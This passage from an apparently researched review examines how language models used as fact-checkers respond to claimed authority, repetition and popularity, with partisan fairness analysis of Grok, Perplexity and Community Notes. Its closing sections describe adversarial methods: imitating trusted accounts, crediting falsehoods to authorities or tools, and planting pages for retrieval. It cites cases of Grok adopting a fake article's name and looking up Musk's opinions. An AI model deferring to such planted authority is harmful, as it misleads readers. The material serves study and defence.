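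The same wrong answer had less influence when it came from the user than when it came from the verified source. The user's message read, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the wrong option. Wrong answers from Grok-4.20 rose by 79.6 percentage points with the verified source and by 0.8 with the user. For GPT-5.4, the source increased wrong answers by 34.5 points and the user reduced them by 3.1. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5, where the user's claim had 85% of the source's effect, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. A reply bot that resists a wrong claim from the person tagging it may therefore still accept one from a web page that calls itself verified.

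### When the prompt states how accurate the source is

A model can't work out from a "verified" note how much to trust the source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. For each question that a model could answer, they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. Some prompts also described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed the source more often as that figure rose.

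Other prompts varied the kind of source. The models followed the user more often than they followed an unnamed friend, but they followed experts, textbooks and independent sources that agreed with each other far more often than the user. Answers returned by a lookup tool were especially influential, and most models shifted nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

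It can be reasonable for a model to defer to an accurate source even when the source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, the source is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. Its endorsement should then multiply the odds of the option it names, against the model's own choice, by 81. A model that had preferred its own answer by 30 to 1 should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the factor is 9, and the model should keep its answer. The proper factors are somewhat lower for the experiment, because it used tempting wrong options, which a fallible source would also choose more often. For a true/false claim, the factors fall to 9 and 1, so a source that is right half the time provides no evidence in a fact-check, although it is useful on a ten-option exam question.

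A model that resists false suggestions may simply be one that rarely changes its answers. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a mixed set in which half the items paired a correct suggestion with a question the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and from a credible source 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was harder both to mislead and to correct, perhaps because it was more confident in its first answers.

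### Sources and users inside the model

Both groups examined the internal workings of open models to see whether following a source and agreeing with a user are the same process. Their answers are mostly compatible, though they appear to conflict.

Kumar and Chopra calculated a "source direction" from the average change in a model's internal numbers when a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, and a "user direction" from the change when a user did. They then deleted each direction in turn. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer and *v* is a direction of length one, deletion replaces *h* with

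h − (h · v)v

which leaves the model with no information along that direction. The table shows how far this changed agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction deleted | When a source endorsed it | When the user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
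| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In all three models, deleting the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place. Deference to sources and agreement with the user were most clearly separate in GPT-OSS. In OLMo-3.1, however, deleting the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as deleting the user direction did. The method was inconclusive for OLMo-2 and Gemma-4.

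The source and user prompts also differed in wording and position, so Kumar and Chopra ran a stricter test with matched wording. They shifted the model's internal activations from the "source" pattern toward the "user" pattern without changing the prompt. This closed 55 to 61% of the gap in agreement between the source and user prompts.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues found the 1,000 weights (numbers a model learns in training) that most supported agreement with a mistaken user and set them to zero. Agreement with users fell, but the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when those were right. A search that used only examples of following a source found roughly a third of the same weights, compared with 70 to 85% when the original search was repeated with fresh examples.

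The two directions in Kumar and Chopra's models also point almost the same way, with cosines between 0.90 and 0.99. They tentatively suggest that a large shared part represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and a smaller part represents who endorsed it. Both sets of results are consistent with this, but neither group has isolated the shared part, and the two experiments used different models.

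### False, overstated and absolutist claims

Authority might matter less when a claim is plainly absurd. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) separately varied the source's authority and the quality of its evidence for 12 health claims. Four were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals cut the hydrogen bonds in human DNA. Four overstated something real, and four put a defensible point in absolute terms, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day brings "zero additional" benefit over 7,500.

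Each model rated its agreement on a seven-point scale and then wrote a counter-claim to its position. The researchers presented that counter-claim back to the model and attributed it to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). They also paired it with one of four kinds of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomised trial. They scored persuasion as the shift toward the counter-claim divided by the product of authority level and evidence level.

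| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With the WHO as the source, ratings of clearly false claims rose by one to two points on the seven-point scale, so Qi and Lerman go too far in describing the models as immune on these claims. The score understates the movement because the shift is divided by 16 when the WHO cites a randomised trial, which turns a two-point rise into 0.125. The models may also have doubted that the WHO had made the claims, in which case their resistance partly reflects a suspicious attribution.

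Even the weakest combination, the Reddit user with the pilot study, moved Llama toward the counter-claim on six of the 12 claims, including the one about 5G. Authority had more effect on GPT-4o. In about three-quarters of comparisons with weak evidence, a professor or the WHO shifted it further than a Reddit user or a dietitian did.

When a model starts out agreeing with a claim, the counter-claim argues against that claim, so a lower rating means the persuasion worked. The paper's appendix does not account for this when it reports that authority backfired on absolutist claims, with Llama's ratings falling three points when the WHO was the source. The main analysis corrects for it and finds no consistent backfire. Average scores were negative for only five of the 48 combinations of model and claim, and the lowest was −0.16, for Llama on vitamin C. Differences between models are hard to interpret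 because each model faced its own counter-claims.

### Popularity, repetition and majority opinion

The best evidence on popularity comes from *Whose Facts Win?* by Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026). They showed 13 open models two tables that described the same invented person, place or product but disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The models couldn't know which value was correct, and both were equally plausible. They then measured how much naming a source for each table changed the models' probability of choosing each value.

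Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Across all 13, government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second. Most models kept the same order when they could also respond that the question had no answer.

Repetition overturned this order. The researchers set a government source against social media users in three ways:

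| Social media side | Average change in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 |

With either kind of repeated table, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. Two people who agree provide more evidence than one, whether their names appear above one table or two, but one person repeating a claim adds none. The models' responses were nearly the reverse. On a platform where many accounts paste the same text, a search could easily return the repeated version. The size of the effect may vary, since *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that repetition affected models differently in simulated social media.

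Schuster and colleagues also ran the most direct test of follower counts. They gave one social media user between 1 and 99 followers and the other between 1,000 and 999,999, and all 13 models tended to favor the more popular account. The models also favored newspapers with a higher circulation. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the size of the number alone didn't explain it. Academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects.

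Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will favor when it has to resolve a conflict. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significantly opposite to the one the model showed.

Majority opinion can also mislead models. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) told models falsely that most people favoured a wrong answer. Accuracy fell even in models that reason at length, although those models were more resistant on factual questions. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models changed their answers more often as more simulated peers committed to a different one, but each extra peer had a smaller effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that a group's size mattered less than whether its members were experts.

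There is little direct evidence on how popularity affects fact-checks by language models. No published experiment appears to have varied likes or verification badges and measured a model's verdict on whether a post is true. Schuster and colleagues varied follower counts, but asked models to choose between two invented facts. Davidson varied engagement figures, but asked models which post broke a hate-speech policy. AlDahoul and Zaki came closest, because they asked models to judge real claims and gave their invented users follower counts. They do not report the effect of those counts, though they could probably estimate it from their data.

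### Bias or reasonable updating

Kumar and Chopra call deference to sources an authority bias. Shapira and colleagues see the same behaviour as part of a useful ability to revise answers when new information arrives. That ability goes wrong when a model gives an assertion too much weight. They think a tester should judge a revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct.

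Several results favour the updating view. The models followed sources more as their stated accuracy rose, and preferred a credible source to the user. A wish to please the user can't explain that. Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief influenced the models about equally in both cases. Qi and Lerman's models gave way less on absurd claims than on exaggerated ones, as one would expect if they were weighing a source against what they already knew. And when two invented facts conflict, it is sensible to favour a civil registry over an unknown account.

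Repetition is the strongest evidence for bias, because showing the same user's table twice gives the model no new information. Irrelevant text has a similar effect. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models read passages on other subjects before judging claims about wind energy. Their acceptance of false claims rose 14 points more than their acceptance of true ones, although they already accepted about 89% of the true claims, which left less room for an increase. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that authority labels pulled models toward both right and wrong answers, sometimes without making them more certain. When a model changes its answer without becoming more certain, the change looks more like compliance than a response to evidence. The pull toward wrong answers is not a fault in itself, since the model can't tell in advance which answers are wrong.

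*Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, discussed earlier, found no detectable link between a source's reliability and how far models moved toward its answer. That seems to contradict the results on stated accuracy. The paper tested older, smaller models, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that models can use a percentage printed in the prompt but are poor at working out reliability from a source's name, which a fact-checker nearly always has to do.

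On balance, the models move in a sensible direction but often too far. Anyone can type the word "verified", and an unnamed verified source shouldn't outweigh what a model has learned about Obama's birth year from thousands of documents. Shapira and colleagues would probably agree, since they treat excessive weight as the failure. The two sides differ more on whether developers can reduce deference without making models harder to correct. No one has yet compared how far these models moved with how far they should have moved under Bayes' rule, so the size of the excess is unknown.

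### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinion of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in Grok's system prompt, the standing text that xAI places before each conversation.

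xAI said a few days later that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, so as to align itself with them. xAI changed the system prompt to say that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Musk hadn't made the claim in question and the users had asked for an opinion, so this was not an attribution effect. But it shows how a model can bring in a favoured authority during retrieval, even when neither the post nor the question mentions that person. An audit that supplies all the documents itself would miss this. It is unclear whether later versions of Grok still do it, as no controlled test appears to have followed. Kumar and Chopra's result for Grok-4.20 can't settle the question because it concerns an unnamed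 verified source.

### From quiz questions to posts

The 45 to 88% range does not estimate how often a fact-checking bot would get a post wrong. In the trivia experiments, the planted answer is presented as help with a question, and the prompt gives no reason to doubt it. A user who asks "is this true?" has already questioned the post. The official-sounding name may also be the claimant's own, rather than that of a separate source. If the county's election office posts that it threw away 4,000 ballots, the checker has to test that statement, and a search may return documents that contradict it.

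When Kumar and Chopra moved the verified-source statement from a note into a block presented as a retrieved document, the share of wrong answers fell in all four models they tested this way: from 85% to 41% in Qwen3.5, from 98% to 70% in GPT-OSS, from 89% to 57% in OLMo-2, and from 83% to 64% in OLMo-3.1. Retrieved text isn't always less persuasive, since Hu and Qu's models gave in more often to a retrieved reference than to a bare assertion, and Shapira and colleagues found tool results especially influential. All of these prompts contained a single planted answer with no competing documents, and none involved a live search.

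The risk may be greatest at the retrieval step, where a checker is actually looking for help and a page that claims authority closely resembles the note used in the experiments. A suitable test would give the model a real post and a fixed set of documents, some supporting the claim and some contradicting it. One set of minimal pairs would vary only who made the claim, and another would vary only who published one of the documents.

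## Who gets corrected, and whether the difference is fair

A model's verdict is only one of the things that determine whether readers see a correction. Selection comes before the verdict and, for a proposed note, human rating comes after it. Claimants can get different treatment at each stage, and the differences multiply:

corrections per post = share of posts selected × share of those judged misleading × share of the resulting notes that raters accept

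Suppose a platform selects party B's posts 1.2 times as often as party A's, its model judges them misleading 1.1 times as often, and raters accept the notes on them 1.5 times as often. B then gets almost twice as many visible corrections per post (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.98), although the model contributed little to the gap. A reply bot's answers go straight to readers, so only selection and the verdict affect how often it visibly corrects each party.

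### Which posts get checked

Popularity openly affects which posts are selected for checking. X's Notable Post Model uses the author's follower count, and people who write notes also seem to favour popular posts. In the sample that Wack and Warren collected, the 15.6% of posts with at least one proposed note held 33.6% of the likes. On average, these posts had about 2.7 times as many likes as the rest. A platform has a good reason to start with popular posts, since a falsehood that five million people see can do more harm than one that fifty see. But a true post from a popular account is also more likely to be corrected by mistake.

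Among posts with a proposed note, popular ones were no more likely to have a note displayed. About 21% of these posts had a displayed note, but they received 16% of the group's likes. Raters could be more lenient toward popular accounts, but a displayed note may also discourage readers from liking a post, so this is weak evidence of leniency.

*Request a Note* (2025) found that contributors were more likely to write notes on posts from right-leaning accounts, and that users' requests had little influence on which posts contributors chose. Contributors may also prefer claims that are easy to assess, in which case accounts that keep their claims vague would be corrected less often.

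Users of reply bots are uneven in which posts they choose to check, too. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) examined 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Most concerned politics, economics and current events. Grok's requesters leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, but users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Part of the reason may be that Republican accounts write more of the posts that spread widely on X.

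Claimants benefit little from being selected under Community Notes, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and readers saw none of them.

### What the model concludes

Both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Sycophancy probably doesn't explain this. The two bots had users from opposite parties, so sycophancy should have pushed their verdicts in opposite directions.

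Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The API versions of Grok did better and did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers. (The slightly different figures given earlier, for 188 posts, apparently come from a later version of the study.) To tell whether the errors fall more heavily on one party, an auditor would need separate agreement rates for each party's posts.

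The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so the public verdict on the claimant depended on which bot the user tagged.

None of this shows an attribution effect. Republicans and Democrats post different things, so a checker that never saw the account could still rate more Republican than Democratic posts inaccurate. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* provides separate evidence of this difference. In one comparison, 11.3% of the links that Republican politicians posted from 2020 to 2022 led to untrustworthy sites, against 0.3% for Democrats.

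To separate the posts from the posters, a tester could take real posts from both parties and show each one to the model under a Democratic and a Republican account. Here is an invented result, giving the share of posts that the model calls false:

| | Under a Democratic account | Under a Republican account |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that Democrats wrote | 30% | 32% |
| Posts that Republicans wrote | 42% | 45% |

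Live data would contain only the 30% and the 45%, a gap of 15 points. The other two cells let us separate the effect of the account from the effect of the posts. Moving the Democrats' posts to Republican accounts adds 2 points, so the other 13 come from the posts. Moving the Republicans' posts to Democratic accounts removes 3 points, which leaves 12 for the posts. Either way, the attribution effect accounts for at most a fifth of the gap.

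The usual precautions for minimal pairs apply here, especially removing posts that reveal their author through phrases such as "my Democratic colleagues and I". The controlled tests described earlier suggest that the party effect is small, but no published study appears to have run this test on posts that users sent to Grok.

Even the 12 or 13 points might not be entirely fair, since a model with a political lean could wrongly reject more of one party's posts even without information about the account. To check for this, fact-checkers would need to judge the same posts without seeing who wrote them.

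### What human raters let through

The best evidence on whose posts end up with notes is from before X allowed AI note writers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
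|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Share of those notes that became Helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Number of Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The first two ratios multiply to give the third, so note writers and raters contributed about equally to the final gap. When the researchers identified party by other methods, they got final ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 81.9% of the posts with Helpful notes, and narrowest on the economy, at 63.7%.

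Renault and colleagues found more posts from Democrats than from Republicans in a random sample of 474,394, so the gap isn't simply due to Republicans posting more. Popularity didn't explain the raters' part of the gap either. After adjusting for verification, follower count, posting volume and topic, the researchers found that the odds of a note becoming Helpful were still 63% higher when a Republican had written the post.

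They conclude that Republicans share more misleading content and that rater bias can't explain the difference. Under the bridging algorithm, a Democratic majority among contributors couldn't get its notes rated Helpful on its own. Yet notes on Republicans' posts made up a larger share of Helpful notes than of proposed ones.

This is a good answer to the worry about a Democratic majority, but it doesn't fully rule out bias, because a camp can also block notes. If left-leaning raters protected Democratic posters more than right-leaning raters protected Republican ones, the acceptance rates would differ in the same direction. Notes on Democrats' posts may also have been weaker. For example, contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 became Helpful. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) provides some evidence against unequal blocking. Its meta-analysis of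 experiments found almost the same average partisan bias in liberals (a correlation of 0.235) as in conservatives (0.255). A real difference between the parties' posts therefore seems the most likely main explanation. Researchers could test it by showing raters the same posts and notes with the poster's name hidden.

Raters can also block a correct note on a false claim. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. In fact, an automated Associated Press feed had added other candidates' votes one minute before Pratt's. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival.

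DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, but X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but failed to win agreement across the two camps, even though the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles had called the claim false. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

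This veto seems to have depended more on the claim than on who made it. Notes failed on posts from anonymous accounts as well as from a well-known polling company and the president. However, most of the posters were probably on the same political side, so the case can't show that their identity made no difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, reach a similar conclusion from 1.9 million notes and data on 13 countries.

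NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for X posts that made false claims about the November 2026 US midterms. In October it reported that 93.1% of the posts had no Community Note and only 13 had one (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). That implies a sample of about 188 posts. An earlier count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74% (Fortune, 2024). The two groups chose their posts differently, so the figures don't show that coverage got worse.

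NewsGuard also found at least four false claims from Elon Musk, X's owner, none of which had a note. This isn't evidence of special treatment, because if 93.1% of false posts have no note, four posts picked at random will all lack one about 75% of the time (0.931⁴). The study shows that X left most sampled falsehoods uncorrected, but it doesn't compare one kind of claimant with another.

### How much a name sways people

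Community Notes raters can see the poster's name, and experiments show that names affect people's judgments. *The source attribution effect* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on this with 2,182 people in Germany, the UK and the US. In one, German atheists and Christians rated how much they agreed with 20 sayings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some participants saw the sayings without a source, and others were told that all 20 came from the Bible, although eight were by Greek philosophers.

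| Average agreement | No source | "From the Bible" |
|---|---|---|
| Atheists | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| Christians | 4.19 | 4.59 |

Just before the 2016 US election, Hanel and colleagues gave 623 Americans quotations from politicians under the right name, under a name from the other party or under no name. Democrats and Republicans each agreed more with a quotation when it carried a name from their own party, even if a politician from the other party had said it. The names doubled the gap between the two groups, from 0.49 to 1.03. Asking people to think carefully made no reliable difference. Names didn't always have this effect, though. In a British experiment, Jeremy Corbyn's name divided Labour and Conservative supporters more than giving no name did, but Theresa May's did not.

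These experiments measured people's agreement, so the fair comparison is with models' ratings of opinions. Converted to a 100-point scale, the results show that attributing a saying to the Bible raised Christians' agreement by about 7 points and lowered atheists' by about 2. Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points. The sayings, sources and settings differ too much for a precise comparison, but models don't seem far worse than people.

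People misjudge sources on factual questions as well. In an experiment described by the Berlin School of Economics, researchers chose statements on which Democrats and Republicans had been equally accurate. Participants still showed a strong partisan bias when estimating each side's credibility.

People's biases are easier to offset than a model's. Democrats and Republicans err in opposite directions, so requiring both to agree can filter out some of their favouritism, though it also blocks notes like those on the Los Angeles votes. A single model has the same bias on every post it checks, so running it again doesn't add an opposing view.

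### Three standards of fairness

If one party shares more falsehoods, even a neutral system will correct its members more often, as Renault and colleagues point out in their study of notes. Whether this is fair depends on the standard, and a platform could reasonably want to meet all of these:

- **Equal verdicts on equal claims.** Changing the claimant's group never changes the verdict.
- **Equal error rates.** True posts from each group run the same risk of a wrongful correction, and false posts have the same chance of escaping one.
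- **Equal chance of being checked.** The platform checks the same share of each group's posts.

Suppose parties A and B each publish 1,200 posts, of which 1,000 of A's and 800 of B's are true. The checker doesn't see which party published a post. It wrongly calls 2% of true claims false when good records exist, and 10% when the news is still breaking. A quarter of A's true posts are about breaking news, compared with three-quarters of B's. The checker therefore wrongly calls false 4% of the true posts it checks from A and 8% of those from B. It catches 80% of the false posts it checks from either party.

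The platform has the capacity to check half of all posts, which it picks at random within each party. The table shows the results of that policy and of two attempts to protect B's honest members. For the last row, we assume that demanding stronger evidence halves the checker's wrongful rejections of B's posts but lets it catch only 60% of B's false ones.

| Policy | Posts checked | True posts wrongly corrected | False posts corrected | Same verdict on the same claim? |
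|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both parties alike | A 50%, B 50% | A 2%, B 4% | A 40%, B 40% | Yes |
| Check B half as often | A 50%, B 25% | A 2%, B 2% | A 40%, B 20% | Yes |
| Demand stronger evidence against B | A 50%, B 50% | A 2%, B 2% | A 40%, B 30% | No |

When the platform treats both parties alike, A gets 100 corrections and B gets 192. Most of that difference is deserved, since B posted twice as many falsehoods, but B's honest members still run twice the risk of a wrongful correction. Checking B less often removes that extra risk but lets more of B's falsehoods through. Requiring stronger evidence to correct B has both effects on a smaller scale, and also creates an attribution effect. With random selection, no policy can meet all three standards as long as the checker is less accurate on breaking news and B posts more of it. If the checker became as accurate on breaking news as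 on older claims, the conflict would disappear.

The best standard for verdicts seems to be treating equal claims equally, whichever group the claimant belongs to. A platform can defend this standard to the person it corrects, and the other policies in the table give one party more room to spread falsehoods. The checker can still give weight to an election clerk's access to the ballots. Unequal rates of wrongful correction are still a useful warning, because they can reveal a subject on which the checker is weak. An equal chance of being checked is harder to defend when some posts reach millions of people and others reach almost nobody. It would make more sense to require it only among posts with similar reach.

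Measuring wrongful corrections on a real platform is difficult because it requires establishing which posts were true. Among questioned posts that Grok judged accurate, Wack and Warren found that fewer than 2% displayed a note calling them misleading. This figure is only a rough estimate of wrongful corrections because Grok makes mistakes too. An auditor would also need a separate figure for each group.

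### When the averages are equal

A checker can treat two groups equally on average and still treat many people arbitrarily. Suppose it checks posts by a million different people, and 2% of its verdicts depend on whether the poster lists a lower-status or higher-status job. Then 20,000 people would have received a different verdict if they had listed the other kind of job. Grok and Perplexity received 1.67 million requests in eight months, so a million verdicts is realistic.

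Now suppose the net gap is zero. For 10,000 of the posts, the checker would say "false" only if the poster had a lower-status job, and for the other 10,000 only if the poster had a higher-status one. If half of the posters in each set have each kind of job, the results are:

| | Called "false" because of their job | Spared a "false" verdict because of their job |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-status posters | 5,000 | 5,000 |
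| Higher-status posters | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Neither group does worse overall, but 10,000 people got a "false" verdict that they would have avoided with a different job in their profile, and another 10,000 avoided one because of the job they listed. These effects cancel out in the net gap, so an audit also needs to measure the flip rate, corrected for sampling noise.

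## How adversaries exploit apparent identity and authority

Most people don't write their profiles with a fact-checker in mind, but an adversary can choose a name, badge, biography and number of accounts to mislead one. Adversaries can therefore exploit an attribution effect even if it averages out to zero among ordinary users.

Suppose someone wants people to believe, falsely, that the county threw away 4,000 mail ballots. They could imitate the election office's account, claim that the office has admitted it, post the story through hundreds of accounts, or publish it on the website of an invented watchdog for a checker to find. If the story were true and they wanted to bury it, they could have a notorious hoaxer post it. They could also leave the claim alone and try to keep a correct note off the post.

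| Method | In the laboratory | On platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted account | Models favor official and popular sources when invented facts conflict | Verified accounts spread false claims, but nobody has measured the effect on a checker |
| Crediting a false claim to an authority | Large effects, mostly on quiz and arithmetic questions | Grok repeated a fake news article that a user had supplied |
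| Repeating a claim through many accounts | Mixed results | Large networks exist, but their effect on checkers is unknown |
| Planting pages for retrieval | Large effects from a single planted document | Chatbots cited a fake human rights group |
| Crediting a true claim to a distrusted source | Small effects on factual claims | No known case |
| Coordinating ratings to hide notes | Simulations only | One documented operation |

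### Claimed and authentic sources

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how 12 open models use answers supplied from outside. They ran more than ten million trials in eight domains, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. To test whether the source of an answer matters, they gave nine of the models multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong answer proposed, such as 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. They presented the same wrong number either as a tool's output or as a sentence from the user.

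All nine models adopted the wrong number more often when it was presented as a tool's output. The name of the tool made little difference, but the user's wording mattered more. Every model adopted the wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points, even though no calculator had produced the number.

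Kawada and Kellis distinguish claimed provenance (the origin stated in the text), role-based provenance (the message's place in the conversation) and authenticated provenance (an origin established outside the text). A model reads only the text. If a user and a tool could both have produced the same text, no rule based on that text can determine which one did, and anyone who can write it gets the extra trust that the model gives to tools. This is a logical limit, so making the model more capable would not remove it. A platform knows which account published a post, but it usually can't authenticate a quotation or a screenshot of a press release in the post.

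The researchers also measured how much of its own earlier opinion a model keeps. In simplified form,

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + push from the proposed answer

where the log-odds compare the proposed answer with the correct one. Under Bayes' rule *w* is 1. It was below 1 in all nine models, and lower for tool outputs than for user sentences. In Llama-3.1-70B it was 0.35 for tools and 0.65 for users. If that model had favored the correct answer by 100 to 1, a user's sentence would reduce this to 20 to 1 and a tool's output to 5 to 1, even before the push toward the wrong answer. An authoritative source therefore weakens the model's existing knowledge as well as adding support for the new answer.

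Models were easiest to mislead with errors they already tended to make. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but adopted other wrong numbers similarly far from the truth only 6% of the time. Asking a model to check an answer didn't reliably help. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong solutions they had correctly rejected in a separate request.

These percentages may not apply to social media posts, which rarely have a single computable answer. The argument about authentication still applies, because the writer of a post or web page can also claim any origin for it.

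### Planted pages that reached chatbots

During a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, disarmed one of the gunmen. A website that imitated the Australian news outlet The Daily Aus instead credited "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious IT worker. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, someone had registered the site on the day of the attack.

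When an X user asked Grok for the hero's real name, it correctly answered al-Ahmed. A second user then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok switched to Crabtree, adding that the prime minister had visited him. Startup Daily reported that Grok repeated the false name to several people over the next hour or so before it began to waver and then called the story fake. Information Age found that Grok still occasionally named Crabtree after that.

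A lack of reliable reporting doesn't fully explain this mistake. Indicator notes that the television network 7News had identified al-Ahmed by about 11 p.m. on the day of the attack, and Information Age dates Grok's first error to early the next morning. The case resembles the calculator experiment, since a user supplied text presented as coming from a more authoritative source. But nobody gave Grok the same text without the imitation news brand, so we can't tell how much the false identity contributed to the error.

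The British think tank Demos tested AI models more systematically on claims from a fake institution, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The institution, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and asked models from five companies about them in English, French and German. They collected 3,000 responses, according to Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation*.

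About 52% of the responses rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. All five models cited the foundation favorably at least once. GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the claim that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian army warehouses.

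The questions came from the foundation's own stories, so these percentages don't apply to answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI replied that the model had been available only to developers and had since been retired. As with Grok, there is no comparison with the same article under a name that doesn't suggest a human rights group.

The size of the wider problem is in dispute. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They repeatedly asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, from two countries, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported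 a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those answers used it to support the false claim.

Nearly all the citations appeared when a narrow question closely matched a Pravda story and mainstream outlets hadn't covered the subject. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that "data voids", or gaps in reliable coverage, explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation of the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

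The study is small, but it is a good reason to doubt that 33% is a typical rate. It doesn't show that planting pages is futile, because a planted page would face the least competition in a data void. The ballot story could fall into a data void, since it concerns a single county and DiResta found that local government sites often block automated retrieval.

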